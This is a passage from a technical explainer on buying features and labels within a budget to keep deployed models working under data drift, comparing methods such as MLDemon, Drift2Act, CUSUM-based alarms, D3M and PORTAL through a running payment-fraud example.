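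Beyer and colleagues illustrated the delay with an artificial stream called gen. At any time, one of its three features is identical to the label, but which one may change every 500 cases. With a window of 500 cases, the method began to prefer the newly useful feature only after new cases had replaced about half the window.

The halfway point follows from the averages. Suppose the old feature had merit $a$ and is now useless, while the new one was useless and will have merit $b$ once the window contains only new cases. When a share $s$ of the window is new, their merits are about $(1-s)a$ and $sb$, so the new feature overtakes the old one at

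$$s = \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

If the two are equally useful, this is half the window, or 250 cases. If the old merit was 0.2 and the new one is 0.6, it takes only 125 cases, and if the values are reversed, it takes 375.

At 10,000 payments a day, new payments replace half of a 500-payment window in 36 minutes, but the window contains only about five frauds, too few for a reliable average. To include 100 frauds, the window must hold 10,000 payments, and replacing half of them takes half a day. If three quarters of the feature's values are missing, the firm needs 40,000 payments to get the same number of known fraud values, and the delay grows to two days. If confirming a fraud takes another 30 days, the policy reacts after about 32 days.

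Beyer and colleagues also tried a separate window for each combination of feature and class. This keeps enough values for a rare class, but some of them may be very old. On most data sets it did about as well as the single window. On electricity prices, the only real stream in the experiment, it did much worse when three quarters of the values were missing, and was barely better than buying features at random.

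### Results against random buying

The experiment used nine data sets, seven levels of missing values from 12.5% to 87.5%, and eight budgets. A budget of 25% allowed one purchase for a quarter of the incomplete cases. Every feature cost 1, so merit equaled separation, and the experiment did not test the trade-off between usefulness and cost.

The table shows the results with 75% of values missing and one purchase allowed for every incomplete case. The scores are Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect predictions. When the policy bought nothing, the program filled in the feature's average or most common value.

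| Data set | No purchases | Random feature | Feature with highest merit | All features known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupancy | 0.364 | 0.497 | 0.918 | 0.948 |
| Nursery | 0.129 | 0.209 | 0.568 | 0.842 |
| Magic | 0.131 | 0.171 | 0.323 | 0.410 |
| Electricity | 0.181 | 0.255 | 0.386 | 0.486 |
| Gen | 0.105 | 0.253 | 0.370 | 0.463 |
| Sea | 0.127 | 0.319 | 0.397 | 0.583 |
| Pendigits | 0.220 | 0.284 | 0.345 | 0.879 |
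| Adult | 0.156 | 0.204 | 0.199 | 0.445 |
| Abalone | 0.163 | 0.200 | 0.197 | 0.252 |

Buying by merit beat random buying on seven data sets and did about as well on the other two. The largest gain was on the occupancy data, where one feature, the day of the week, was highly predictive. Two alternative entropy-based measures often did better on data with categorical features, but they took longer to compute because they require sorting numerical values into bins first.

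These results are limited evidence about drift. Six of the nine data sets had no drift, because they were ordinary collections of records that the program shuffled and fed in one at a time. The comparison also lacks a policy that ranks the features once at the start and never updates the ranking. On the occupancy data, such a policy might have done as well by always buying the day of the week. On gen, which does have drift, random buying scored higher than buying by merit when only 25% of values were missing and the budget was at its maximum.

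The choice of budget manager made little difference. The percentile filter was slightly ahead overall, most visibly on gen, where it scored 0.179 to the spending counter's 0.152 with 75% of values missing and a 25% budget. But each stream was run only once, and chance differences were at least as large. With half the values missing and a full budget, both managers buy a feature for every incomplete case, yet their scores on gen were 0.465 and 0.431.

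### Buying several features at different prices

In 2022, Büttner, Beyer and Spiliopoulou removed the two main restrictions by allowing several purchases per case and features with different costs. Beyer's *Stream Learning with Entity-Centric Models and Active Feature Acquisition* (2024) describes this work and what followed.

The simplest strategy, *k*-Best, proposes the missing features with the highest merit, up to *k* of them. Another, *k*-GlobalBest, proposes only missing features that rank among the top *k* overall, so it proposes nothing for a case that already has those *k*. A third keeps adding the best missing feature as long as this raises the case's average merit.

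They also replaced the quality score with the *gain* in quality. Suppose three features have merits of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Payment A lacks the feature worth 0.4, and payment B lacks the one worth 0.5. Buying the missing feature brings either payment's quality, the average merit of its features, to 0.33, so the original score gives the budget manager no reason to prefer either. But A's quality rises by only 0.03, from 0.30, while B's rises by 0.08, from 0.25, so the new score is higher for B.

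The gain can be negative even for a feature that could well improve the prediction. If a payment has only the feature worth 0.5, adding the one worth 0.4 lowers the average to 0.45, so the gain is negative and the policy is unlikely to buy the second feature.

The percentile filter also had to change to handle different prices. The new version divides the budget per case by the average cost of recent purchases. With a budget of 1 and an average cost of 4, it buys features for about a quarter of cases. It then adjusts that share as spending moves above or below the budget.

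On eight ordinary data sets, buying up to two features per case had the best average rank, followed by buying one. With generous budgets, strategies that bought few features left money unspent and performed worse. Strategies that bought many features overspent more often. Buying up to 100 exceeded the budget in about 33% of runs, compared with 0.2% for buying one.

The 2022 study also included seven artificial data sets in which the label depends on whether the sum of several features is odd or even, so no feature is informative alone, as with the card and billing countries in the earlier example. Random buying beat every proposed strategy on these data sets. Beyer attributes this partly to the simpler budget manager used with random buying, which tended to complete cases by buying small, cheap sets of features.

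Scoring features separately can also waste money on duplicates. If a firm adds an exact copy of its best feature, the copy has the same merit, and the policy may buy both. Beyer is developing a method that takes candidate sets from the branches of a decision tree, where splitting on the copy after the original adds no information. Early results show that the method avoids duplicates, but its scoring still needs work.

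### Filling in a value instead of buying it

A firm need not buy a feature that it can predict from the ones it already has. Filling in a missing value with an estimate is called *imputation*. The 2023 version of the method checks for this before each purchase:

1. For each pair of features, train a small model to predict one from the other, using about 25 recent cases, and record its error on a scale from 0 to 1.
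2. For each missing feature, choose the available model with the lowest error.
3. Take the largest of these errors and subtract it from 1 to get a confidence score for the case.
4. If the budget manager approves a purchase but the confidence is high compared with recent cases, impute the values and keep the money.

Suppose a payment lacks two features, which the firm can predict with errors of 0.05 and 0.30. The confidence is 0.70. If the firm wants only the first feature, the poor prediction for the second still lowers the confidence and may lead to a needless purchase. Scoring only the features the firm is considering would avoid this.

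In tests on six data sets, the method cut spending by 1% to 27% on average, and classification performance did not differ significantly. The following table gives the savings in one setting, with half of the values missing and a budget of 1 per case. It also shows how the pair models performed in a separate comparison with filling in the average or most common value.

| Data set | Spending saved | Pair models compared with simple imputation |
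|---|---|---|
| Adult | 31% | Worse |
| Cfpdss (artificial) | 23% | Better |
| Magic | 15% | No significant difference |
| Pendigits | 8% | Better |
| Electricity | 4% | No significant difference |
| Nursery | 0% | Worse |

The largest saving was on the adult data, where the pair models did worse than simple imputation. The saving was probably large because many purchases on this data set added little, so skipping some of them did no harm. The savings are somewhat optimistic because they come from the most economical setting that still performed similarly on each data set, whereas a firm would have to choose the setting before seeing the results. The setting is the share of incoming cases whose confidence counts as high, and it ranged from none on the nursery data to half on the magic data.

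The method can also stop buying features when information is scarcest. A case with no known features has a confidence of 0. With eight features and 90% of values missing, about 43% of cases have no known features. If the firm sets the rule to count more than about 57% of cases as predictable, the cut-off can fall to 0. Every case then counts as predictable, so the policy may stop buying altogether.

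Drift also makes it risky for the firm to always impute one feature from another. The relation between the two may stop holding, and the firm could keep using it because imputed values, unlike purchased ones, cannot show the change.

### Features that nobody buys

A policy that estimates a feature's usefulness from its true values can't detect that the feature has become useful if nobody buys it. If the last estimate was low, the policy doesn't buy the feature, so it gets no new values that could raise the estimate. Beyer, Büttner and Spiliopoulou warn in *Challenges for Active Feature Acquisition and Imputation on Data Streams* that avoiding expensive features can delay the discovery that they have changed.

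The experiments above largely avoid this problem because the program deleted values at random. Even with 87.5% of values missing, each feature was still visible for free in one case in eight. With a device lookup, the firm sees the result only if it pays.

The usual remedy is *exploratory buying*, or buying some features at random to find out whether they have become useful. Suppose the payment firm has stopped using a lookup that costs 0.05 and wants to see its result for 30 frauds before judging it again. Thirty frauds are enough to detect a large separation but not to measure it precisely.

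| Share of payments explored | Cost per day | Frauds seen per day | Days to see 30 frauds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 1 | 30 |
| 10% | 50 | 10 | 3 |

The larger sample costs 45 more a day. If each unit of money would otherwise save 3.6 in fraud losses, as in the earlier example, the firm gives up 162 a day in savings. If using the lookup again would save 1,000 a day, finding out 27 days sooner is worth 27,000. The larger sample therefore pays for itself if such a change happens at least once every 167 days, approximately. A firm with ten unused lookups would have to spend 500 a day, a fifth of its budget, to explore them all at this rate.

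Exploration works only if the purchases are random, so the firm should estimate how useful a rarely used feature is from the exploratory purchases alone.

A firm can buy some features after the label is known, which is much cheaper. It could buy the lookup for a day's 100 confirmed frauds and 100 randomly chosen genuine payments for 10 in total. This works only if the supplier can still return the result as it stood at the time of the payment. If the supplier has since linked a device to fraud, the updated result would make the lookup seem more useful than it was.

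### Learners that acquire features as they go

*Online Budgeted Learning for Classifier Induction* (Fainman, Shapira and colleagues, 2019) describes policies that include some exploration when buying features. They first spend 20% of the budget on every feature of the first cases in the stream. One policy then chooses features at random, with probabilities proportional to each feature's variance divided by its cost. For example, a phone's location sensor uses 140 milliamps and its accelerometer uses 10, so if their readings vary equally, the policy is one fourteenth as likely to choose the location sensor. Another policy follows the branches of a decision tree and spends any remaining budget by the variance rule.

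These policies beat random buying on four of the five data sets. The exception was a set of phone-sensor readings with 561 features, where random buying did as well or better at budgets of 30% and above. Fainman and colleagues attribute this to their policies repeatedly buying a small set of features and leaving more promising ones unexplored.

The experiment did not test drift, and both policies would probably adapt slowly to it because they learn from all past cases instead of a recent window. Variance is also only a rough guide to usefulness, since a feature that varies randomly can have high variance without helping the prediction.

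*Opportunistic Learning* (Kachuee, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) uses reinforcement learning to choose which features to buy. One neural network predicts the label, and another estimates how much each missing feature would change that prediction per unit of cost. The policy usually buys the feature with the highest estimate, then uses the actual change in the prediction to improve its estimates.

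At first, every purchase is random. The random share then falls to 10%, which may be too little to notice later drift. One of the data sets has 45 features, so 10,000 purchases at that share would include only about 22 randomly bought values for each feature. If 1% of cases were frauds, the firm would need about 45,000 purchases to get one randomly bought value of a given feature from a fraud. A firm could raise the random share again after a drift alarm, as Castellani and colleagues do with the label budget.

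The reward also has a weakness under drift because it measures how much a prediction changes, whether or not the prediction becomes more accurate. Suppose a familiar device no longer indicates that a payment is genuine. Until the prediction network learns this from new labels, the device lookup still changes its predictions sharply, so the policy keeps buying the lookup.

### Choosing features that hold up under several shifts

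Instead of tracking drift, a firm can choose features that work acceptably under a range of possible conditions. *Distributionally robust feature selection* looks for the set $S$ whose worst result across a chosen set of distributions $Q$ is as good as possible:

$$\min_S \max_{q \in Q} \mathbb{E}_q[L(S)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(S) \le b,$$

where $L(S)$ is the loss when the firm uses the features in $S$, $c(S)$ is their cost and $b$ is the budget.

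For the payment firm, the lookup plan catches 22.5 frauds a day at worst, when fraudsters use their victims' devices. The second-model plan catches 45 a day in either condition, so it is the robust choice.

In ordinary conditions, this choice costs the firm 1,800 a day. A firm that tracks drift avoids most of that loss, but if it takes ten days to notice each change, it loses 45,000 before switching to the second model and 18,000 before switching back. Tracking is therefore better only if ordinary periods last longer than 35 days on average.

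Robust selection protects only against the conditions in $Q$. If a telephone scam makes both the lookup and the second model useless, and the firm has never considered such a shift, the calculation will not reveal the problem. A firm that uses a robust set therefore still needs some exploratory buying.

### What the methods assume about labels

The methods differ in how much they depend on labels from the stream:

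| Method | Labels needed to choose features |
|---|---|
| Merit from a recent window | A label for every case in the window |
| Imputation before buying | None for the imputation, but merit still needs them |
| Variance policy | None |
| Decision-tree policy | A label for every case, after its features have been bought |
| Opportunistic learning | Labels for some cases, after the prediction |
| Robust selection | None from the stream, but labelled past or simulated cases for each condition |

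Fainman and colleagues treat labels as free, but a payment firm has to pay for a review or wait for a customer's report. The first labels to arrive can also hide feature drift, because they come from the payments the firm chose to review.

Suppose the firm uses the lookup plan and treats every payment as genuine until it learns otherwise. Its analysts review only flagged payments, so every fraud they find has a flag. If a flag counts as 1 and no flag as 0, the lookup's separation appears to be about 0.97, although its true value is 0.57. When fraudsters move to their victims' devices, the true separation falls to 0.21, but the apparent separation only falls to 0.96 because every fraud the analysts find still has a flag.

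Merit calculated from these early labels would therefore barely reflect the change. The firm can wait until customers have reported the other frauds, or it can calculate merit from payments it picked at random for review.

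## Spending labels to find out whether the model has got worse

A firm can use randomly chosen reviews to measure how useful its checks are and also to audit the model. Most audits find nothing wrong, so the firm wants to pay for them only when something has changed. The inputs are the obvious place to look for a change, and monitoring them costs nothing.

But a change in the inputs doesn't show whether the model has got worse. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, trained a model to predict income from Californian census-survey records and applied it elsewhere. Its error was 17.1% in California, 14.9% in the District of Columbia and 27.8% in South Dakota. The average inputs in the District of Columbia and South Dakota differed from California's by similar amounts, so an alarm based on that difference would sound in both places or in neither.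 Errors can also rise without any change in the inputs, as in the telephone scam.

Most of the rules below therefore use labels to measure the error. They differ in whether they also use the inputs to decide when to buy labels.

### Buying labels on a schedule or after a warning

The simplest rule follows a schedule. Ginart, Zhang and Zou (2022) describe a version in *MLDemon* in which a batch of consecutive items is labelled, then none until average spending falls back to the budget. The error rate in the latest batch is the estimate until the next one. With a 1% budget and batches of 100, the payment firm would label 100 payments and skip the next 9,900, or one batch a day. If that batch always falls at three in the morning, it may be a poor guide to the afternoon. Labelling every hundredth payment costs the same and avoids this problem.

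The label rate a firm needs depends on how fast the error can change. Suppose it changes by at most $\Delta$ per input and the firm wants to know it to within $\varepsilon$. One estimate takes roughly $1/\varepsilon^2$ labels and stays good for about $\varepsilon/\Delta$ inputs, so the label rate is about

$$\frac{1/\varepsilon^2}{\varepsilon/\Delta} = \frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon^3}.$$

If the error rate can drift by one percentage point over 10,000 payments, estimating it to within 5 points takes about 400 labels every 50,000 payments, or 0.8% of payments. Estimating it to within 2.5 points takes about 1,600 labels every 25,000 payments, or 6.4%. Halving the tolerance multiplies the share of payments that need labels by eight. Ginart and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no rule can improve on this labelling rate by more than a logarithmic factor.

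Under *request-and-reverify*, which Yu, Wang and Príncipe proposed in 2018, the firm buys a batch of labels only when a statistical test finds that the model's confidence scores have changed by more than a set amount. The rule is close to optimal if the test fires as soon as accuracy collapses. But if the test misses the collapse, the firm buys no labels and doesn't learn that the model has got worse. Ginart and colleagues show that the rule has no useful worst-case guarantee, whichever detector it uses.

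Their own rule, MLDemon, keeps the schedule but lets the inputs postpone a batch:

1. After each batch, compare the change in accuracy since the previous batch with the change in the inputs, and fit a straight line to all such pairs.
2. When the next batch is due, use the line and the assumed limit on drift to judge whether the accuracy could have moved by more than the tolerance.
3. If that is unlikely, wait for one more input and judge again. Otherwise, buy the batch.

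If the inputs have been a poor guide to accuracy, the line predicts badly and MLDemon goes back to its schedule. It can also wait longer when the model's accuracy is far from the limit that matters to the firm, because a rough estimate is enough. In the worst case it does no better than periodic sampling, so any saving depends on whether the inputs help predict changes in accuracy. The guarantee also assumes that the data change gradually, which would not hold for a scam that starts overnight.

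### Certifying that recent error is low

The rules so far estimate the error and leave the response to the firm. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, let the model keep working only while labels show that its recent error is acceptable. Their system, Drift2Act, draws a random sample from the latest inputs, buys the labels and adds a margin for sampling error to the sample's error rate. The result is an upper bound $U_t$ on the model's true error $R_t$ over that window, with

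$$P(R_t \le U_t \text{ at every time } t) \ge 1-\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is a risk of failure that the firm chooses. If $U_t$ is below the firm's limit, the model carries on. If not, the system hands cases to a fallback, such as human review, and schedules a return to an earlier model or a retraining.

This can take many labels even when nothing is wrong. Suppose the limit is 20%, the sample error is 10% and $\delta$ is 5%. A standard margin for a single look at $n$ labels is $\sqrt{\ln(20)/2n}$, or 12.2 points for 100 labels and 8.7 points for 200. With 100 labels, the bound is 22.2% and the model fails the test, although its sample error is only half the limit. Drift2Act needs a wider margin than this, because its bound must hold at every look.

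The inputs influence how many labels Drift2Act buys, but it always chooses the cases to label at random from the window. Choosing the most suspicious cases instead would invalidate the bound.

Lamaakal and colleagues tested the system on two image collections and a synthetic stream, with a limit of 20% and labels that arrived 50 steps late. The table shows results for Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals. Costs are in units the researchers chose, where a label costs 0.05 and a retraining costs 12.

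| Method | Safety violations | Total cost | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | 46 | 3.2 | 210 |
| Retraining on a schedule | 9 | 41.5 | 96 |
| Constant adaptation | 3 | 58.0 | 74 |
| Drift2Act without the bound | 7 | 18.7 | 98 |
| Drift2Act with the bound | 0 | 24.6 | 62 |

On the harder of the two image collections, the bound reduced violations from 11 to 1. The table has no error bars, so small differences may be due to chance. The ranking by cost could also differ for a firm whose labels are more expensive. Late labels are another problem, because if a bank learns of a fraud after a month, the bound describes the model's error a month ago.

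### Combining a few labels with many predictions

A firm can learn more from each label if another model predicts labels for the unlabelled cases. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* uses the true labels to correct those predictions.

Suppose the payment firm's second model marks 150 of the day's 10,000 payments as fraudulent, which would put the deployed model's error at 1.5%. Analysts review 500 other payments, chosen at random, and find five frauds, while the second model marks eight. The second model overstates the error by three payments in 500, or 0.6 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 0.9%. If the second model usually agrees with the analysts, this estimate varies less from sample to sample than one based only on the analysts' labels.

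The general formula gives the predictions a weight $\eta$:

$$\hat{R} = \eta\,\bar{\ell}_{\text{pred, unlabelled}} + \big(\bar{\ell}_{\text{true, labelled}} - \eta\,\bar{\ell}_{\text{pred, labelled}}\big).$$

Each $\bar{\ell}$ is the average loss on the set of cases named in the subscript, calculated with true or predicted labels. With $\eta = 0$, the firm uses only its true labels. The method sets $\eta$ from recent data and raises it when predicted errors follow the true ones closely. If the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same distribution, the estimate is correct on average even when the predictions are poor, though the firm then saves fewer labels.

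In the experiments, each step had one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones. On images with gradually increasing noise, the true error passed the limit at step 600. The alarm came at about step 760 with labels and predictions, and at about step 800 with labels alone. A method that used no labels never raised an alarm. When a small language model began to receive questions it could not answer, the error passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500 with labels and predictions, and at about step 530 with labels alone. Better predictions from GPT-4.1 brought it forward to about step 450.

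These are modest savings, and the experiments allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, which many firms would find too high. The method also monitors the average error since monitoring began, so a long period of low error delays the alarm. Suppose the payment firm's model has had a 1% error for 100 days, the limit is 1.5%, and the error then doubles to 2%. The running average takes another 100 days to pass the limit, however many labels the firm buys. A firm that needs to catch sudden changes should either restart the average regularly, which will cause some extra false alarms, or use a statistic in which past low error can't offset recent high error.

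### An alarm that forgets good performance

Cao uses such a statistic, known as a CUSUM. It starts at zero, and after each input it becomes

$$U_t = \big[1+\lambda R_t(L_t-\tau)\big]\max(1,U_{t-1}).$$

Here $R_t$ is 1 if the firm bought a label and 0 if it didn't, and $L_t$ is 1 if the model was wrong and 0 if it was right. $\tau$ is the highest acceptable error rate, and $\lambda$ is a bet that sets how strongly each label counts. The alarm sounds when $U_t$ reaches a threshold $A$.

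In the income task, $\tau$ is 20.12%. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a wrong prediction multiplies the statistic by 1.40 and a correct one by 0.90. If the true error is at the limit, these factors average 1. At South Dakota's error of 27.8%, the statistic grows by about 1.7% per label. The maximum in the formula keeps earlier correct predictions from pulling the starting point below 1. Since nobody knows the new error rate in advance, Cao runs several bets side by side and averages the results.

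The statistic does not use the inputs, so a change in them, however large, cannot cause a false alarm. As long as the error stays within the limit, the chance of an alarm in the first $m$ inputs is at most $m/A$. If $A$ is one million, that chance is at most 1% over the payment firm's first 10,000 payments.

A limit on the *average* time between false alarms would be much weaker. Cao constructs a monitor that makes one random choice at the start. With 99% probability it raises an alarm immediately, and otherwise it labels every input and waits for a threshold 100 times as high. Its average time to a false alarm is still at least one million inputs, so a monitor can meet this kind of limit and still be useless. A firm should therefore ask how likely a false alarm is within a week or a month.

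### Why waiting for the next label costs time

Cao's main result is a lower limit on the delay between a harmful change and the alarm. The limit applies to the worst case, in which the change comes at the least convenient moment. Let $b$ be the share of inputs a firm labels in normal conditions and $r$ the error rate after the change. For any rule that uses only past labels to decide when to buy the next one, the delay is at least about

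$$\frac{\log A}{h(r)} + \frac{1}{b}, \qquad h(r)=r\log\frac{r}{\tau}+(1-r)\log\frac{1-r}{1-\tau}.$$

The first term is the time needed to collect evidence even if the firm labels every input. $h(r)$ measures how much evidence an average label provides that the error is $r$ rather than only $\tau$. It shrinks as the new error $r$ gets closer to the limit $\tau$, which makes the first term larger. For South Dakota, $h(r)$ is 0.0169, and with $A$ at one million the first term is about 820 inputs.

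The second term is the wait for the next label:

| Label rate in normal conditions | Evidence | Waiting | Lower limit on delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 820 inputs | 100 inputs | 920 inputs |
| 0.5% | 820 inputs | 200 inputs | 1,020 inputs |
| 0.2% | 820 inputs | 500 inputs | 1,320 inputs |

A rule that labels one input in 100 leaves gaps that average about 100 inputs. If the change comes just after a label, there is no new information about it until the next label. A firm can choose the gaps at random or shorten them after errors, but it can't shorten all of them and stay within its budget. Cao proves that no such adjustment removes the $1/b$ term.

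Inputs keep arriving during the gap and cost nothing, so a rule that monitors them can react sooner. Cao's input-triggered rule divides the stream into blocks and compares each block's average input with the average in normal data. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the firm buys every label in the next block. The threshold is set so that a share $b$ of blocks triggers by chance in normal conditions, which keeps average spending within the budget. When a harmful change also shifts the inputs, almost every later block triggers, so the $1/b$ term disappears, leaving the evidence term and some smaller logarithmic terms.

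The proof of this advantage assumes the inputs follow a normal distribution and shift by a fixed amount. It doesn't cover weak input changes or changes that come some time after the error has risen.

When errors are rare, the evidence term matters far more than the wait. Suppose the payment firm accepts an error of up to 1.5% and fraud doubles from 1% to 2%. With $A$ at one million, the firm needs about 18,000 labels before the alarm. At a 1% label rate, the wait adds only 100 payments, or less than a quarter of an hour. But 18,000 reviews cost 90,000, or 36 days of the firm's whole budget.

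The budget in Cao's theorem applies only to normal conditions, and a rule may label everything once it detects signs of harm. The payment firm's analysts can't label every payment. If they never audit more than 100 payments a day, collecting the evidence takes about 180 days.

### How the triggers performed

Cao compared the input-triggered rule with rules that alternate between sampling and pausing. While sampling, these rules buy every label and keep a score that rises after errors and falls after correct predictions. When the score drops below zero, they stop buying labels for a fixed time. In normal conditions, they soon pause again after resuming. After a harmful change, the score eventually climbs high enough to keep them sampling.

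In a synthetic test where the error rose from 7% to 14% and the limit was 10%, the input-triggered rule raised an alarm after about 1,300 inputs at every budget. The fastest of 12 rules based on label history took 4,692 inputs at the largest budget and 20,601 at the smallest. The extra delay of these rules, compared with labelling everything, was 33 to 39 times the theoretical wait of $1/b$. After a change, they can stop requesting labels several times before they collect enough evidence to keep requesting them. It is an open question whether a better label-history rule could come close to the lower limit on delay.

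The real-data tests used the income task and a second survey task on travel times, each with three states where the model's error was above the limit. The input-triggered rule took 1,063 to 2,030 inputs on the income task with a 1% budget, and 1,245 to 2,230 with a 0.2% budget. Across both tasks, the fastest label-history rule took 3.4 to 19.5 times as long, with the largest gaps at the smallest budgets. The label-history rules had some advantage in this comparison, since Cao supplied them with the exact starting error and picked the best of three designs after seeing the results.

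The ranking reverses when only the labels change. Cao tested this by changing which predictions were wrong while leaving the inputs unchanged. The input-triggered rule then collects labels only in blocks that set it off by chance, so evidence comes in very slowly.

Cao's *hybrid rule* guards against this by running an input trigger and a label-history rule side by side. Each gets half of the budget and can trigger a label purchase on its own, and all the labels feed the same alarm. The table shows the average delay, measured in inputs, and in brackets the number of runs out of 500 that raised no alarm within 200,000 inputs. The average counts each of those runs as a delay of 200,000 inputs.

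| Task and label rate | Input-triggered | Label history | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, 1% | 136,060 (153) | 4,906 (0) | 9,614 (0) |
| Income, 0.2% | 193,622 (458) | 18,957 (0) | 41,934 (4) |
| Travel time, 1% | 191,466 (411) | 11,052 (0) | 18,634 (0) |
| Travel time, 0.2% | 200,000 (500) | 42,502 (2) | 70,236 (49) |

When the inputs stayed the same, the hybrid took about twice as long as the label-history rule to detect a change, mostly because it had half the budget to search for that kind of change. When the inputs also changed, its delay was within 3% of the input-triggered rule's. A firm that doesn't know which kind of change to expect should therefore prefer the hybrid to either rule alone.

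### The bill for a harmless change

Input triggers can use up labels on harmless changes in the data. The District of Columbia's inputs differ from California's, so nearly every block looked unusual and the input-triggered rule bought more than 99.7% of all labels, even though the model did better there than in California. In Alaska, another harmless case, both this rule and the hybrid bought about 99.98%.

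The firm had set its trigger on Californian data, and the rule doesn't limit spending once the inputs have changed. If December's foreign purchases set off such a trigger, the payment firm would owe 50,000 a day for reviews instead of 2,500 until the inputs changed back.

One remedy is to treat the new inputs as normal once labels have shown that they are harmless. Cao tried a variant of this on the income task only, where it reduced the number of labels bought in the District of Columbia. A rough calculation suggests that a single test on only about 550 random labels would show with 95% confidence that the model is still acceptable in the District, because its error there is 5.2 points below the limit. A firm should also put a hard limit on audit spending, or charge for labels with the adjustable price described earlier, though either would make a real failure take longer to detect.

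Cao's paper is a recent single-author preprint, and Cao discloses using language models to help develop the proofs. The bound holds in the limit as the false-alarm threshold grows and the label rate shrinks, so it may be loose at the settings a firm would use. Both real tasks come from the same survey. The two weaknesses of input triggers are easier to accept than the exact figures because they follow from how the triggers work.

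### Monitoring without any labels

Some firms can't buy labels for live cases at all, or get them too late to be useful. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose a detector called D3M for this situation. It looks for inputs on which slightly different versions of the same model disagree:

1. Train the model with a last layer that holds a range of plausible weights instead of a single set. Drawing from this range gives many versions of the model.
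2. Take a batch of held-out inputs from normal conditions. For each version, count how often its predictions differ from the main model's, and record the highest rate of disagreement.
3. Repeat this on many such batches to learn which rates are normal.
4. Do the same for each batch of live inputs, and raise an alarm if the highest rate is above, for example, 90% of the normal ones.

If the live inputs come from the same distribution as before, about 10% of batches raise a false alarm. Step 4 needs only the model and the recorded rates. Detectron, an earlier detector based on disagreement, has to retrain a model for each test and needs the training data, which can be a problem for a hospital that isn't allowed to keep patient records on the monitoring device.

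In tests on data where the model's accuracy was known to fall, D3M detected the drop from 50 inputs in 69% of cases on heart-disease records, 74% on everyday photographs and 99% on tissue images. Detectron detected it in 82%, 83% and 96% of cases, respectively. D3M's results on the heart-disease records varied widely between runs. D3M raised few alarms on hospital data from 2018 onwards, where a model that predicts deaths stayed about as accurate as before.

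The theoretical guarantees hold only under assumptions about how the data change and how the true labels behave, and a firm without labels can't check those assumptions. D3M also assumes that harm comes with a change in the inputs, so it would miss the telephone scam. A detector that doesn't use labels can prompt an audit, but the absence of an alarm doesn't prove that the model still works. The same is true of margin density, the share of inputs close to the model's decision boundary, and people can also learn to evade this measure.

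### Watching the proportions of predicted labels

Detectors based on the model's confidence can miss a change in how common each class is. If sports stories replace half of the business stories in a news feed, and the model is equally confident about both, its confidence scores stay much the same.

The predictions themselves reveal the change. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, tested this with language models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as the topic of a news story. Their test counts the predicted labels in a window of 50 cases and compares the counts $O_k$ with the numbers $E_k$ expected from earlier data:

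$$\chi^2=\sum_k\frac{(O_k-E_k)^2}{E_k}.$$

Suppose four topics used to be equally common, so the expected count in a window of 50 cases is 12.5 for each. If the model now predicts 26, 12, 7 and 5, the test statistic is 21.5. In a single window, it would exceed 7.8 by chance only 5% of the time. Saeed and colleagues used simulation to set the alarm threshold so that at most 5% of whole streams without a change had a false alarm. The test detected 95% to 99% of the changes in class proportions that detectors based on confidence or on the model's internal representation of the input had missed.

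Rare classes need a larger window, since 50 payments contain on average only 0.5 frauds. But if fraud doubled, the payment firm's lookup would flag about 457 payments a day instead of 400. That is nearly three standard deviations above normal, so the firm could notice the increase within a day without labelling any payments.

The test doesn't show whether the change does harm. One model that Saeed and colleagues tested classified 92.3% of news stories correctly when the most common topic was ten times as frequent as the rarest, but only 86.3% when it was 100 times as frequent. The accuracy of a smaller model that they had trained further dropped only from 90.1% to 89.0%. An alarm from this test is therefore a good reason to run some random audits.

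### Deciding whether to intervene

Once an audit finds a problem, the firm has to decide whether a proposed remedy would help, since a remedy can make the model worse. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from image recognition. A common correction recalculates some of the model's internal averages from each batch of incoming images. It worked well when the batches contained a mixture of classes, but when images of the same class arrived together, accuracy fell to 22.6%, compared with 50.9% without it.

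Their method, PORTAL, spends one label budget on choosing between the old model and the alternatives for each batch. All candidates make their predictions before any label arrives, so a single label tests every one of them. Where they agree, they are all right or all wrong, and a label can't separate them. PORTAL therefore buys labels where the candidates disagree and stops in either of two situations:

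- no result from the remaining labels could change the choice;
- the largest accuracy gain still possible is worth less than the next label costs.

Suppose the payment firm is considering a retrained model that differs from the old one on 300 of the day's 10,000 payments. The firm has reviewed 200 of these, and the new model was right on 160 and the old one on 40. The new model is ahead by 120, so the remaining 100 payments can't reverse the result. The firm can stop and save the 500 that the remaining reviews would cost. If it had labelled payments at random from the whole day, only about three in every 100 labels would have helped with the choice. But labels bought only where the models disagree can't also be used as an audit.

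PORTAL reached 51.3% on the images that arrived one class at a time, slightly above the unchanged model. In another test, always applying an alternative set of predictions lowered accuracy by 5.8 points. Zhang and colleagues gained 2.3 points by getting labels for three examples per batch and applying the alternative only when it made fewer mistakes on those examples. When one correction nearly always helped, PORTAL came within 0.4 points of the accuracy achieved by applying it every time. PORTAL needed 612 labels to do this, while a simpler selection method needed 7,065.

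Checking first can also reduce the benefit of a correction. On a large set of corrupted images, always applying the correction reduced the error by 1.4 points, while applying it selectively reduced it by only 0.6. A firm with good evidence that a correction works should probably apply it without checking first and audit the result.

Saeed and colleagues use a stricter test before they replace a model. They compare the old and new models on 80 held-out cases and count only those where exactly one model is right. If the new model is right on ten of these and the old one on four, a result at least that good for the new model would happen by luck 9% of the time, which is below their limit of 10%. If the split is nine to four, the figure is 13% and they keep the old model. The new model must also lose no more than five points of accuracy on older kinds of data. With a small language model, this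 procedure did better than all the methods they compared it with. With a larger one, it scored 0.4 to 1.4 points below them because the test rejected some useful updates.

### Matching the audit to the drift

| Expected drift | Auditing rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
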